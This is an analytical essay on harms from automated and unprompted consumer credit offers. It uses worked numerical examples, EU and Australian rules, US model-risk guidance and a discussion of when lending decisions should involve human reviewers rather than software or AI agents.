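Belton and colleagues didn't include a wrongful approval among their cases. In practice, rights to review also mostly miss wrongful approvals, because someone who has just received money has little reason to question the decision.

In an invented example, a lender receives 10,000 applications, approves 7,000 and refuses 3,000. It is wrong about 5% of each group, so it makes 350 wrongful approvals and 150 wrongful refusals. Suppose 20% of the wrongly refused applicants ask for a review, but only 1% of the wrongly approved borrowers do so in time. If reviewers correct 80% of the mistakes they see, they fix 24 of the 150 wrongful refusals (16%) and about three of the 350 wrongful approvals (less than 1%).

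Article 18(8) doesn't limit the right to people who were refused. The borrower in the earlier $500 example who had lost her job could ask for a review on the day the money arrived, but she would have little reason to, because the loan has just solved her most urgent problem. By the time she finds that she can't repay, she has spent the money, so a reviewer who agrees that the lender should have refused her can't put her back where she was.

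Under Article 18(7) of the directive, a lender that assessed her wrongly can't cancel or change the agreement to her detriment for that reason, unless she hid or falsified information. She therefore doesn't risk losing the loan by asking for a review. She can also withdraw from the agreement within 14 days, but only if she returns what she borrowed.

There are good reasons to keep the right to request a review. The wrongly approved borrower arguably needs less help because she agreed to the loan, while the refused applicant had no choice. Reviews also show a lender some of its wrongful refusals, which never appear in its loss figures. And people who ask for a review often offer a new fact, like the man whose severance pay would last until his pension began.

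The objection is weaker when a bad loan makes money for the lender, as in the $500 example. The borrower won't report the problem, and the lender's profit figures won't show it, during the months when a review could still limit the damage.

Unprompted offers widen this gap. People the lender leaves out get no refusal, and those it selects get what looks like good news. David Harris, the Commonwealth Bank customer with a gambling problem, had no refusal to contest because the bank gave him the higher limit he asked for. A right to request a review would probably not have stopped the increase, but a reviewer who had heard the recording of his call and had the authority to refuse him might have.

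## Rules and designs that restrict the offer itself

A reviewer might have stopped David Harris's limit increase, but so might a rule that kept the Commonwealth Bank from inviting him to apply for one. Such a rule works even when nobody notices that the model's assessment of a customer is wrong. The bank approved 71,800 applications from pre-assessed customers in three months. Reviewing each for 30 minutes would have taken 35,900 hours, while software could have checked them all almost at once for a recent missed payment or a recorded call about gambling.

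A rule treats everyone who meets its conditions alike, so it will block some offers that would have helped and let through harmful ones that its writers didn't foresee.

### What the EU bans and what it allows

Article 17 of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the Consumer Credit Directive, requires member states to prohibit lenders from granting credit to consumers "without their prior request and explicit agreement". According to the preamble, this covers, for example, sending out pre-approved credit cards that nobody requested or raising a card or overdraft limit without asking, but it should not stop lenders from advertising or offering credit to their customers, including at the checkout.

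The ban therefore applies to granting credit, not to offering it. A bank breaks the rule if it raises a customer's limit without her agreement, but it can raise the limit if it first sends her a message with the new amount and an "accept" button, and she clearly agrees. Article 15 rules out pre-ticked boxes, but a single tap may well be enough. An app can still select which customer gets an offer, how much to offer and when to send it.

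Other articles regulate the message. Under Article 13, a lender must clearly tell a consumer when it has based a personalized offer on automated processing of her data. The customer with the severance payment would learn that software had selected her, but not that it had classified her as still employed. A message such as "we estimate that you earn $4,800 a month" would be more useful, because she could see that the estimate was wrong.

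Article 7 prohibits wording that may create false expectations about the availability or cost of credit. A lender that writes "$500 is ready for you" before assessing the customer could be in breach. Article 8 requires every credit advertisement to warn that borrowing costs money, and bans advertisements that suggest credit would improve the consumer's finances or that existing debts hardly matter to an application. Member states may also ban advertisements that stress how easy or fast the credit is. Greece has used its discretion to ban advertising a discount that depends on taking credit, according to the law firm Bernitsas in *Greece's New Consumer Credit Framework Is Now In Force* (2026). Neither article limits whom a lender targets or when.

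The directive covers the small loans that apps tend to offer. Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026), an article on the Irish rules, notes that the previous directive generally left out loans under €200 and that the new one has no minimum. The directive still excludes credit to businesses, so a seller who gets an unprompted offer from a payment platform has none of these protections.

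Consumers also depend on their own country's legislation. Cyprus News Agency's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements* reports that the European Commission began proceedings against 23 member states for not notifying it that they had fully written the directive into national law. Ireland and Greece were among them, and both now have laws in force.

### Lending only when repayment is likely

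Article 18 applies once the customer has responded to the offer. The lender must assess her creditworthiness thoroughly and in her interest, to prevent irresponsible lending and over-indebtedness. It must appropriately verify the information it uses, and it may not rely on her credit history alone. It may lend only if the assessment indicates that she is likely to meet her obligations as agreed. The Austrian law firm Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners, in *The New Consumer Credit Law Amendment Act 2026 (VerKRÄG 2026)* (2026), lists this condition among the changes to Austrian consumer credit law and notes that mortgage lenders already had a similar rule.

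According to the preamble, the lender should consider the living expenses of the consumer and her household. This is closer to Justice Middleton's dissent in the Westpac case than to the majority's view that a lender may choose its own method. A bank that compared her income only with a statistical benchmark would probably have trouble showing that it had considered her own expenses.

But the condition depends on the assessment's result, so a wrong assessment can satisfy it. The software in the severance example gave all 100 customers an 11.2% risk of default, so repayment looked likely for all of them. The duty to verify her income is more likely to expose the mistake, if the lender asks for something more recent than her last few deposits. A lender that knew about the job loss would find a new loan hard to justify, because the preamble gives losing a job as an example of when a borrower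 is likely to default.

The directive also doesn't define "likely". Of the customers with severance pay, 60% would have repaid, so repayment was more likely than not, but few people would call the loan safe. It is also unclear how the condition applies to someone who would repay on time by leaving her electricity bill unpaid. She would meet her obligations under the agreement, but an assessment in her interest should count the unpaid bill against the loan. National courts will have to decide how much the phrase "in the interest of the consumer" adds.

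Article 18(10) requires a lender to reassess a customer with updated information before significantly increasing the credit on an existing loan or card. Harris's new limit would have been 30% higher than his old one, so a bank making the same offer under this rule would probably need more than a form it had filled in for the customer.

### Who pays for a misreading

Article 18(7) stops a lender from canceling a loan or worsening its terms because the lender's own assessment was wrong, which also changes who pays for the mistake. Suppose a lender gives the customer with severance pay the $3,000 loan from the earlier example and finds out after two instalments that she has no job. She has paid $567 of the $3,400 she owes and has about $2,834 of her severance left. If the lender could cancel the loan, it could demand the remaining $2,833, which is nearly everything she has.

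Under Article 18(7), the lender has to keep to the schedule. The borrower makes a third payment and runs out of money in the fourth month unless she has found work. If she never pays again, the lender has collected $850 and lost $2,150. The rule gives her time to look for a job, and the lender that misjudged her bears the loss.

The shift is only partial, because the borrower still owes the money and the lender can pursue her for missed payments. A lender also loses nothing if the misreading was profitable, as in the $500 example, where it earned $100 from the borrower who had lost her job.

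The preamble allows member states to provide further remedies for breaches of the directive, including compensation and a reduction in the cost of credit. If a lender failed to assess the $500 borrower properly and had to return her $300 in fees, it would lose $200 on her instead of earning $100, and her own loss would fall from $380 to $80. At a misreading rate of 20%, the lender's average earnings would drop from $80 to $20 per loan, giving it a reason to improve the model.

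This works only if enough borrowers get their money back. The lender's loans to the borrowers it misread would stay profitable overall until it refunded a third of those borrowers, and few of them are likely to complain. A regulator would have a much larger effect if it ordered refunds for everyone affected.

The exception for consumers who hid or falsified information gives lenders a reason to ask about recent changes in income, because a lender that never asked would struggle to claim that the customer hid them.

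### Australia's ban on invitations

Australia's first attempt to restrict credit card offers took effect in July 2012. It prohibited card issuers from sending unsolicited written offers of a higher limit unless the customer had consented. The Consumer Action Law Centre, a consumer group, warned in *Government warned that new credit card regulation may require running repairs* that the rule's ambiguities would lead lenders to try to evade it.

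Banks began collecting consent before the ban started. American Banker's *Australian Regulator Slams Issuers For Misleading Credit-Limit Campaigns* describes how Westpac asked cardholders to "opt in" to future invitations, and 3,700 agreed. ASIC objected that the campaign falsely implied that customers had to act urgently. Westpac agreed to withdraw and change the messages. Money Management's *Westpac the second major bank to test credit invite law* (2012) notes that the Commonwealth Bank had already drawn ASIC's attention over a similar campaign.

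Card issuers also moved their offers to the phone and the internet, which the ban on written offers didn't cover, according to a government consultation paper described in Banking Day's *Credit card rules to be overhauled*. The government proposed to ban all unsolicited offers of higher limits and to stop issuers from asking for consent. The wider ban began on July 1, 2018, according to *1 in 3 Australians regret increasing their credit limit*, by the comparison site Finder. When the Commonwealth Bank sent its letters to Harris in 2016, written invitations were still legal with consent.

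ASIC found that the balances on which Australian credit card holders were paying interest fell by 39%, from A$31.2 billion in January 2017 to A$19 billion in December 2022. The interest charged fell by 44% and fees by about 14%. But this is weak evidence of the ban's effect. The comparison starts 18 months before the wider ban and includes the pandemic, and the government had planned the ban together with a stricter test of whether customers could repay their whole limit.

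In Finder's survey, 43% of the cardholders who had raised their limits had asked without being prompted, which suggests that banks had prompted most of the others. More than a third of the people whose banks had approached them regretted the increase. Without the same figure for people who asked unprompted, it is hard to know how much of this regret came from the invitation rather than from having more credit.

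A better test would compare customers who just met the banks' criteria for sending invitations with those who just missed them. Before the ban, only the first group received invitations. If invitations led people into debt, the difference in debt between the two groups should have shrunk after the ban.

An EU country might be able to copy Australia. The directive generally forbids national rules that differ from its own, even ones that protect consumers better. But Article 17 covers only the granting of credit, and the preamble allows states to ban advertisements they consider risky. A state could argue that an unprompted offer to someone in financial difficulty is such an advertisement, though a lender would probably challenge this.

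### Checking the customer before sending an offer

Short of a ban, a lender can stop sending offers to customers who show signs of distress. Its software checks a list of blocked customers just before sending each message. A returned direct debit, a missed repayment, a payment to a debt management firm or a call about gambling could each block offers for, say, 90 days. The customer can still apply for credit during that time.

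If the bank had recorded Harris's call, this rule would have stopped it from sending him a letter ten days later. He could still have asked for the increase himself, as he had said he might. The rule also misses the customer with severance pay, who has a high balance and no returned payments.

The choice of warning signs determines how many people lose offers. Among the UK applicants whom Kim and colleagues studied, blocking offers to people with frequent returned direct debits would exclude just over a quarter. Blocking offers to people with frequent overdrafts would exclude two-thirds, including some with stable finances who could have replaced an expensive overdraft with a cheaper loan.

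Lenders may want a similar filter for commercial reasons. *Real-Time Risk-Aware Marketing As A Service*, an undated page from the US credit-scoring company FICO, apparently from about 2017, tells the story of Tom, who has lost a well-paid job and is struggling with a mortgage larger than the value of his house. A few hours after talking to his bank's collections team, he visits the bank's website and sees an offer to borrow more against the house, because the bank's information about his difficulties isn't available to its marketing system.

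FICO proposes checking a customer's risk at the moment of the offer. It says smaller lenders typically send offers in quarterly batches, so someone who loses her job after the lender draws up the list may still get one. FICO also says that the people with the most debt are the most likely to respond, and that the lender's risk department then rejects them. Checking first would spare Tom the offer and save the lender money.

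FICO sells this service as a way for lenders to grow, and the check removes only customers the lender would not want. It would catch Tom, who is a bad credit risk, but not someone who repays every advance while falling behind on her other bills. It could also exclude a customer who struggled with repayments a year ago and has since recovered, if the lender keeps old collections records in the check. To protect borrowers as well as itself, the lender would have to add to the check signs of hardship that don't predict a loss.

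### One question to the borrower

To help prevent the severance misreading, a lender could also ask about changes that the bank feed can't show: "Has your job ended, or do you expect your pay to fall in the next three months?" How the lender asks matters a lot, as Harris's tick-box form showed. The question should come before the customer sees an amount, with no answer filled in and no hint about which answer leads to a loan.

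Some people will lie because they need the money, and others don't yet know they are about to lose their jobs. The question may also exclude people who answer honestly but could repay from savings or a partner's income. For them, a "yes" should lead to a further question or a referral instead of an automatic refusal.

To see what these checks could achieve, suppose the lender in the $500 example selects 1,000 customers, of whom 200 have lost their jobs and 800 have a brief cash gap. Everyone who receives the offer accepts it. Assume that withholding offers after signs of distress removes half of the customers who have lost their jobs and a fifth of the others. Assume also that, when asked the question, 60% of those who have lost their jobs say so and 2% of the others answer "yes" by mistake.

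| Check | Lost their jobs, still get a loan | Brief gap, still get a loan | Share misread | Total effect on borrowers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% | $40,000 loss |
| Suppression | 100 | 640 | 13.5% | $9,200 loss |
| One question | 80 | 784 | 9.3% | $4,900 gain |
| Both | 40 | 627 | 6.0% | $13,000 gain |

The question does better here because it is more precise, turning away 16 people with a brief gap, compared with 160 under suppression. But if fewer than about 54% of those who had lost their jobs admitted it, borrowers would still lose on average. The last row also assumes that people with no visible signs of distress are as honest as the rest, which a lender would need to check.

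### Waiting periods

A delay between the offer and the money can help even if it only gives the customer time to think, and the study of the Mexican lender suggests that a few hours can reduce defaults. A longer delay can also show whether a customer received a bonus or severance pay, which no analysis of the earlier payments could. If the lender holds its $3,000 offer until after the next payday, only the customer who received a bonus will have been paid as usual.

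The same delay would make the $500 loan pointless, because a borrower whose pay is a few days late needs the loan before the pay arrives. Waiting until payday is therefore better suited to larger loans without an urgent purpose. Even then, it misses people who are working out their notice or who lose their jobs later.

A lender also has to decide whether the customer agrees before the wait or after it. Delaying the payout protects her from present bias better than delaying when she can accept the loan. If she accepts now and gets the money next week, the purchase doesn't tempt her as an immediate reward, as it would if she waited a week to accept and then got the money at once.

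Waiting periods are hardest on people with emergencies. Someone who needs a car repaired by morning may turn to a more expensive lender that pays at once. One compromise is to impose the wait only on loans the lender suggested and pay out immediately to people who apply on their own. The lender would then have to treat an application made shortly after an offer as a response to it. Otherwise, a customer could avoid the wait by closing the message and opening the application page.

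The Consumer Credit Directive has no waiting period for loans. It requires lenders to provide the terms "in good time" before the customer commits. If she gets them less than a day before, the lender must remind her between one and seven days after she commits that she can withdraw, but she may have spent the money by then. The directive is stricter about insurance that a lender requires with a loan. Consumers must have at least three days to compare policies, and the offers must stay the same during that time.

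Greece gives borrowers something similar for the loan itself. Bernitsas reports that Greek law binds a lender for at least 14 days to the terms it has provided. Customers can think without losing the offer, but they don't have to wait, so the rule mainly helps people who already feel able to put off the decision.

### Limits on repeat borrowing

A cap on repeat loans is aimed at a different error, in which the model treats a permanent shortfall as temporary. For the person who takes a $100 advance every week, a limit of one a month would cut the yearly fees from $260 to $60. It would also force her to deal with the shortfall sooner, which could be painful if she has no other way to cover it.

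The $500 loan works much like a series of one-month loans, because a borrower who can't repay is charged another $75 each month. If a rule limited these fees to two and nothing else changed, the borrower who had lost her job would be $230 worse off instead of $380, and the lender would lose $50 on her instead of earning $100. The offer would then do no harm on average as long as the misreading rate was no higher than 16.4%, compared with 10.6% without the limit.

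A cap can't prevent the first harmful loan. It also does little if each lender counts only its own loans, since many users of cash-advance apps owe money to several apps at once. Australia's presumption of hardship for people who have recently had two other small loans avoids this problem. A lender elsewhere could look for repayments to other lenders in the customer's bank feed, although it would see only the accounts the customer had linked.

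A cap on the number of loans is most likely to hurt people for whom frequent borrowing makes sense. A seasonal worker might take five advances over the winter, avoid a larger overdraft charge each time, and stop in the spring. A cap that leads to a conversation after the third loan would be easier on this worker than a flat refusal, but it would require staff.

### A stop rule for early missed payments

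The rules described so far act on individual customers. A stop rule halts a whole stream of offers when early results are worse than expected.

Suppose a lender expects 4% of borrowers to miss their first payment if the model has assessed them correctly. It makes 200 loans to a particular group of customers, so it expects eight missed payments, and it stops sending offers to that group if there are 15 or more. The lender can apply this rule without working out which borrowers were assessed wrongly. If the true rate is 4%, the rule will stop the offers by mistake about 1.5% of the time. If assessment errors have raised the rate to 10%, it will stop them about 90% of the time.

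The rule can act only after some loans have gone wrong, so it protects later customers but not the first 200. It also requires the lender to find out quickly whether customers can repay. That is possible with short advances, but customers with severance pay can make three monthly payments on a $3,000 loan before they run out of money, so the lender would repeat the same mistake for more than three months.

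The rule can also miss the most profitable misreadings. The borrower in the $500 example pays her fee on time for four months, so a rule that counted missed fees would not flag her. The lender should treat it as a warning when she pays the $75 after the first month but can't repay the $500. The rule will still miss someone who repays on schedule by cutting back on food.

When the rule stops offers to a group, customers who would have benefited lose them too. If the lender tested 50 groups once each, it would have a slightly more than even chance of stopping offers to at least one by mistake. Raising the limit to 16 or 17 missed payments would reduce false alarms but also catch fewer real problems. After any stop, someone has to investigate and have the authority to keep the offers switched off.

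### Monitoring borrowers and the US guidance on models

A lender can't tell from repayment figures alone whether any of these safeguards works, so it also needs to find out what happens to its borrowers. It could adapt the earlier test of timing by selecting 10,000 customers for an offer, randomly withholding it from 1,000 of them, and using the bank feed to compare the two groups over the next 60 days.

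The harm could be serious and still hard to detect. Suppose 12% of the customers who got the offer went overdrawn, compared with 10% of those who didn't. With groups of this size, that difference is barely larger than chance could easily produce. But if a fifth of the customers accepted, and the offer had no effect on the rest, the loan would have raised the risk of an overdraft by ten percentage points for those who took it. A lender would have to repeat the comparison or withhold more offers to be confident in the result.

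In the United States, the main official guidance on checking bank models doesn't require a bank to measure whether its borrowers are better off. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), a joint document from the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC, replaced the agencies' 2011 guidance in April 2026. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" associated with models, and discusses these consequences mainly as a risk to the bank.

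Some of its recommendations could still help borrowers. It advises banks to compare a model's output with actual outcomes, to check whether customers or markets have changed, and to subject models to "effective challenge". The term means criticism by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough influence to change it. The guidance also warns that an accurate model can be risky if a bank misuses it.

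Whether these checks would reveal a misreading depends on what the bank says the model is for. The guidance recommends stating the model's purpose clearly at the start and judging results against its objectives. If the purpose in the $500 example is to find customers with a brief cash gap, a reviewer can check how many borrowers had lost their jobs. If it is to rank customers by expected earnings, the model may appear to work well at a misreading rate of 20%, because earnings are slightly higher than with no errors. The model in the severance example could also pass, because its average was right, unless the bank found out which borrowers had lost their jobs.

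The agencies will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank that lends through an app may be smaller than that, but the guidance can still apply if it relies heavily on complex models. Banks that buy models from other companies should still validate and monitor them.

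The guidance also excludes fixed rules that aren't based on statistical or economic theory. It covers a machine-learning model that estimates the probability of default, but probably not a rule that blocks offers for 90 days after a returned payment. A bank could therefore follow the guidance closely and never test whether its safeguards work. The guidance also leaves out systems that produce text (generative AI) or carry out tasks with some independence (agentic AI). KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI models, including these two kinds.

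## Which lending choices should stay with people

A bank can block some offers by rule and test its models thoroughly, but it still has to decide who makes the remaining lending decisions. The usual case for involving people is that lending takes judgment. That is too vague to settle whether a person should look at a $100 advance, a mortgage or both. A more exact version of the argument has four premises:

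1. Some lending choices depend on facts or values that the lender's data don't contain.
2. The model can't reliably tell which cases these are.
3. A wrong decision in such a case does serious harm that is hard to undo.
4. A person with time and authority would decide these cases better.

If a choice meets all four conditions, there is a good case for leaving it to a person. Fewer choices meet all four than the argument's supporters tend to assume.

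### Testing the premises

Lenders' data lack some important facts. A bank feed doesn't show that a large deposit is severance pay, or that an applicant without a salary will start drawing a pension in ten months.

Value judgments are a harder case. A lender can use data to predict how many borrowers will default at each cutoff, but not to decide how many defaults are acceptable for the sake of the borrowers who benefit. Whoever sets the software to maximize profit makes that decision. This is a reason for people to choose the model's objective, but not much of a reason for a loan officer to review every application. The borrower's values also matter, such as whether she would give up restaurant meals to keep a house. She knows this better than a loan officer does, and the lender can use software to ask her.

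If a model could identify the cases it can't judge well, the lender could safely automate the rest. In the severance example it can't, because it gives all 100 customers the same 11.2% risk, which is correct on average. This is also a problem for people who want human review. Software can't refer doubtful cases to a person if it can't find them, so the lender has to check everybody, a random sample or nobody. But once someone has investigated a few of the severance cases, the lender can have its software treat any unusually large payment from an employer as ambiguous. The model still can't tell which customers lost their jobs, but the lender knows which ones to ask.

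The harm is more serious and lasting for some loans than for others, and the lender's loss is a poor guide to it. Suppose a borrower owes $300,000 on a house worth $400,000, defaults, and the forced sale brings in $340,000 after costs. The lender gets all its money back, but the borrower loses her home and $60,000 of her $100,000 in equity. A wrongful refusal can also do lasting harm, for instance if the applicant loses a house to another buyer.

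The claim that a person would decide better is the weakest of the four. Loan officers in the studies were generally worse than models at weighing recorded facts and helped mainly when they learned something new. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that people decide better when they can discover a relevant fact the model lacks and have no sales target or personal tie to bias them. Even this claim rests mostly on evidence about profit and repayment, not borrowers' welfare.

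The argument also leaves out the alternatives to human review. A person may decide better than the model, but the lender could also ask the customer one question, wait until her next payday or send no offer. To justify having a person decide, the lender also has to show that no cheaper safeguard would work as well. For small loans, a cheaper safeguard often would work as well.

### Objections and replies

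People are biased and get tired, and lenders have difficulty measuring how much this affects lending decisions. A bank can test a model on a million invented applications and compare how it treats men and women before using it on real applicants. It can't test a loan officer this way, and the same officer may decide differently late on a Friday. Applicants with unusual circumstances, whom human judgment is supposed to help, are especially exposed to these problems because the bank has few similar cases to compare with theirs.

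This is a good argument against giving officers broad discretion, but a weaker one against having them establish facts. If an officer confirms that an applicant has a new job, records the evidence and has the model recalculate her risk, his opinion of her matters less, though he may still demand more proof from people he distrusts. The lender should therefore check whether officers accept the same evidence equally often from different groups.

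Review costs could also shut out people who need small loans. If the lender in the earlier example reviewed every $300 loan at $15 each, it would have to raise its fee from $30 to about $46 to keep the same profit, even if the higher fee caused no more defaults. It might instead stop making such loans, and some borrowers would then turn to a more expensive lender. This seems a decisive reason not to review every small loan, but the lender could still check a random 1%, which would add an average of only 15 cents to the cost of each loan.

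Refusing to lend also does harm. In the Nigerian trial, the gains from credit seemed largest for unemployed people and those with low scores, whom a protective reviewer would be most likely to turn away. Reviewers see the bad loans they failed to stop but rarely hear what happened to the people they refused, so they may become too cautious. They therefore need the power to approve as well as refuse, and lenders should test refusals by making a small random share of the refused loans. This concern is weaker when a lender withholds an unprompted offer, because the customer can still apply.

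In the long run, better data may be the most serious challenge to human review. Most of the misreadings described so far involve a missing fact, and many such facts can be added to the data. Once a payroll feed shows job losses, a review that was worthwhile last year may waste money, so lenders should keep testing whether their reviewers still find anything. But some facts may never appear in a feed, such as a customer's plan to leave her job. Collecting more data also reduces borrowers' privacy. Imagining predictions that are never wrong helps show which reasons for human decisions would still hold with better data.

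### Two perfect predictors

Suppose a machine always predicts correctly whether a borrower will repay a particular loan. Of 100 people who want the $600 car repair loan, it identifies the nine who would default, and the lender refuses them. The lender no longer needs a loan officer to judge repayment. But six of the other 91 will repay only by falling behind on their rent. The machine predicts that they will repay, just as it does for the other 85, and the lender earns $80 from each.

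The machine would also make "phantom help" easier, because a lender that refinances struggling homeowners would know which ones will lose their homes anyway.

The nine people the lender refuses may also lose something. One of them might have kept her job because of the repair, and the loan might have been worth having even though she would have defaulted. Until now, other borrowers' fees have covered the lender's losses on loans like hers. Whether they should keep doing so is a question of fairness, which can't be settled by predicting who will default.

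If a better machine could predict exactly how each possible loan would affect a borrower's life, compared with no loan, a loan officer would have no facts to add about the consequences. Most of the case for reviewing individual loans would disappear, but three reasons for human decisions would remain.

A lender might not act on a correct prediction of how a loan will affect the borrower. Suppose the lender's software correctly predicts that one loan would leave a borrower $45 better off and earn the lender $75, while another would leave her $20 worse off and earn the lender $150. Which loan the lender offers her depends on what it has set the software to maximize.

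People would also have to decide what counts as being better off. A woman who borrows to pay for her brother's funeral might be poorer for two years and still be glad she took the loan. She has a stronger claim than the bank to weigh those effects. Even if the bank could predict them perfectly, it should tell her what it expects and let her choose, unless it has another reason to refuse.

A refused applicant may reasonably want a person to explain the decision and take responsibility for it. That person needs the authority to correct a mistake but doesn't have to make the original decision.

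No lender has a machine like either of these, so there are still good reasons for people to review some individual loans. Those reasons weaken as the lender's information improves, but people will need to choose the objective however good the information gets.

### Rival ways to divide the work

In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) propose giving a loan officer or risk manager the final say on bank loans. Their framework rates both an AI system's influence on a decision and the consequences of a mistake as low, medium or high. Loan approval rates high on both, which calls for their strictest form of oversight, "human-in-command". The officer considers circumstances such as a recent job change and is "not merely reviewing edge cases". Elsewhere, the paper recommends a less strict form for credit approvals, in which a person validates the system's output before it takes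 effect.

This approach doesn't rely on software to find its own mistakes. But Kandikatla and Radeljić list the consequences for loans as financial losses, regulatory penalties, damage to the lender's reputation and breaches of fair-lending law, and only the last directly concerns applicants. They also don't distinguish between loans by size, so a $100 advance would get the same oversight as a mortgage. The lender that needed 67 reviewers for 8% of its cases would need about 830 to review them all.

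Some regulators also want people to check AI credit assessments. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) quotes Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority, as saying that the results "should be checked with humans". She wants oversight at several points in the process, not just at the end. She doesn't say in the article whether someone must check every loan or only a sample.

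A cheaper approach is to have people handle only the exceptions, which Fintech Takes describes as the 5% of decisions where "the rulebook stops applying". This is affordable and gives staff the cases where a conversation is most likely to help. But someone has to recognize the exceptions, and the customer with severance pay looks normal, so the lender would still need to review a random sample of apparently normal cases.

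In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that other officials had warned that checking individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage generative AI. They wanted financial institutions to assign responsibility for the entire process. One version of the article attributes this view to executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities. Another names Iosco, an international body of securities regulators, instead of the FSB.

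In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, the Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that having a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent is "unlikely to be realistic" (quoted in Banking Exchange, *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*). Some regulated firms agree. At roundtables held in late 2025, several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes, according to the Bank of England's summary (2026). These firms would probably save money if regulators accepted that view.

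None of these remarks is specifically about consumer loans. The idea still has an advantage in lending, because a manager responsible for how borrowers fare can fix a model that affects thousands of people. The manager doesn't see individual cases, though, and nobody can hold them responsible for harm that the bank doesn't measure. Where an individual mistake could be disastrous, holding managers accountable is therefore a poor substitute for reviewing each case.

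The FSB's guidance supports both. Its June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), calls for overseers with "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene" and lists appeals against loan denials as a form of oversight. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final version, published in October, calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and clear triggers for when an agent must get a person's approval.

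Fintech Takes proposes that AI agents do the checks that were too expensive for people to do. An agent could phone an employer to confirm that an applicant still works there, or dispute an error in the applicant's credit file. Staff would design policies, handle exceptions and talk to customers who want a person to take responsibility for a mistake. If this worked, a lender could perhaps check every $300 loan, which would greatly weaken the objection about cost.

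The essay claims that agents can already do such work with "financial-services-grade reliability" but gives no test results. Spinwheel, which sponsored it, sells consumer credit data and would benefit if lenders believed the claim. The essay does acknowledge that a customer's request may change as one agent passes it to another, and that the people who most need an agent may be least able to afford one.

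The FSB has become more cautious about agents too. Its draft suggested that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees", but the final version dropped this advice. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that agents' actions and capabilities "can also change over time". A lender could begin by having agents and staff separately check the same 500 applicants' jobs, then comparing both sets of answers with payroll records. It would need to repeat the test whenever the agents changed. Good results would justify letting agents collect facts, but not letting them decide what to do about a borrower who has lost her job.

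### How the public judges automated mortgage decisions

*People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 777 people in the United States about human and automated decisions. Each participant considered one of four scenarios. In the mortgage scenario, a company charges a high or low interest rate depending on the applicant's risk of default. Participants rated how acceptable they found both kinds of decision on a five-point scale, and the table shows the share who found each at least somewhat acceptable.

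| Scenario | Human decision | Automated decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Job application | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Health insurance | 49% | 48% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |

Participants' preference for people was statistically significant in every scenario except insurance, so they weren't simply hostile to software. In the mortgage scenario, they mentioned immigrants and gig workers with short credit histories, and people who had recovered from earlier difficulties. They also worried that an employee's mood or prejudices could affect the rate. Some favored software because it can process many applications quickly and consistently.

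Survey participants who had to trade fairness against accuracy mostly chose accuracy. In the mortgage scenario, 75% preferred the more accurate options, even though these were moderately or strongly biased. But the survey's example of bias was a system that favors brunettes, and people might answer differently about racial bias.

The scenarios were hypothetical, and a mortgage is very different from a $100 advance. The survey is a reason to let mortgage applicants speak to a person if they want to. It is weak evidence that the person would make a better decision, because participants judged what was acceptable without seeing how human or automated decisions turned out.

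### Seven lending choices

The best arrangement depends on the lending choice. The last column of the table shows when the lender should depart from its normal practice.

| Choice | Normal practice | When to depart from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small repeat loan on steady income | Software decides | The customer borrows constantly |
| Unprompted offer after a sign of distress | No offer | The customer applies on her own |
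| Limit increase | Software decides, but only on request | The increase is large, or the customer has disclosed a problem |
| Large secured loan | A person decides with the model's help | The borrower is only refinancing at a lower cost |
| Refusal of an unusual applicant | A person reviews the case before the refusal is final | The loan is too small to pay for a review |
| Relief for a borrower in difficulty | Software can grant it, but only a person can refuse it | The borrower needs a long-term arrangement |
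| The model's objective and thresholds | Senior managers decide | Never |

A customer who asks for a $100 advance on a steady salary should get an automated decision. Having an employee review the request would cost $15, three times the $5 fee, and one mistaken advance usually does little damage. A refusal could easily cost her more than a mistaken advance would, such as in overdraft charges. The software should confirm that her last paycheck arrived on time and count how often she borrows. If she takes an advance every week, an employee should talk to her about why her pay keeps running out.

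When a customer shows a sign of financial distress, sending no credit offer is better than having a person review the offer. The chance of misreading the sign is high, and the customer loses little if the lender waits for her to apply. A reviewer would have to be very good at catching misreadings to do more good than withholding the offer, and a reviewer with a sales target probably wouldn't be. The lender should exempt offers that reduce what the customer already pays.

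A higher credit limit is harder to assess than a loan, because the customer may not use it until her circumstances have changed. Suppose a bank raises her limit by $5,000 in March, when she has a steady job, but she loses the job in September and borrows the full amount in October. Neither software nor a loan officer could have predicted this in March. An automated check is enough for a modest increase that she requested, and the bank can repeat the check before she borrows heavily against the new limit. If she asks for a large increase, or has told the bank about a gambling problem, as David Harris did, a person with the power to refuse should make the decision.

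Human review is easiest to justify for a large secured loan. If an officer's time costs $30 an hour, ten hours of review cost $300, or 0.1% of a $300,000 mortgage. The borrower could lose her home, and she usually expects to wait for a decision anyway. But in the car-loan experiment, underwriters did worst on complicated loans, so the officer shouldn't just replace the model's estimate with an impression. The officer could better spend those hours verifying the borrower's income, asking about her actual expenses and discussing what she would do if her pay fell. The officer can then rerun the model with the corrected facts and explain in writing any departure from its result. If the borrower only wants to refinance the same debt with lower payments and a lower total cost, the risk is much smaller, and software could decide.

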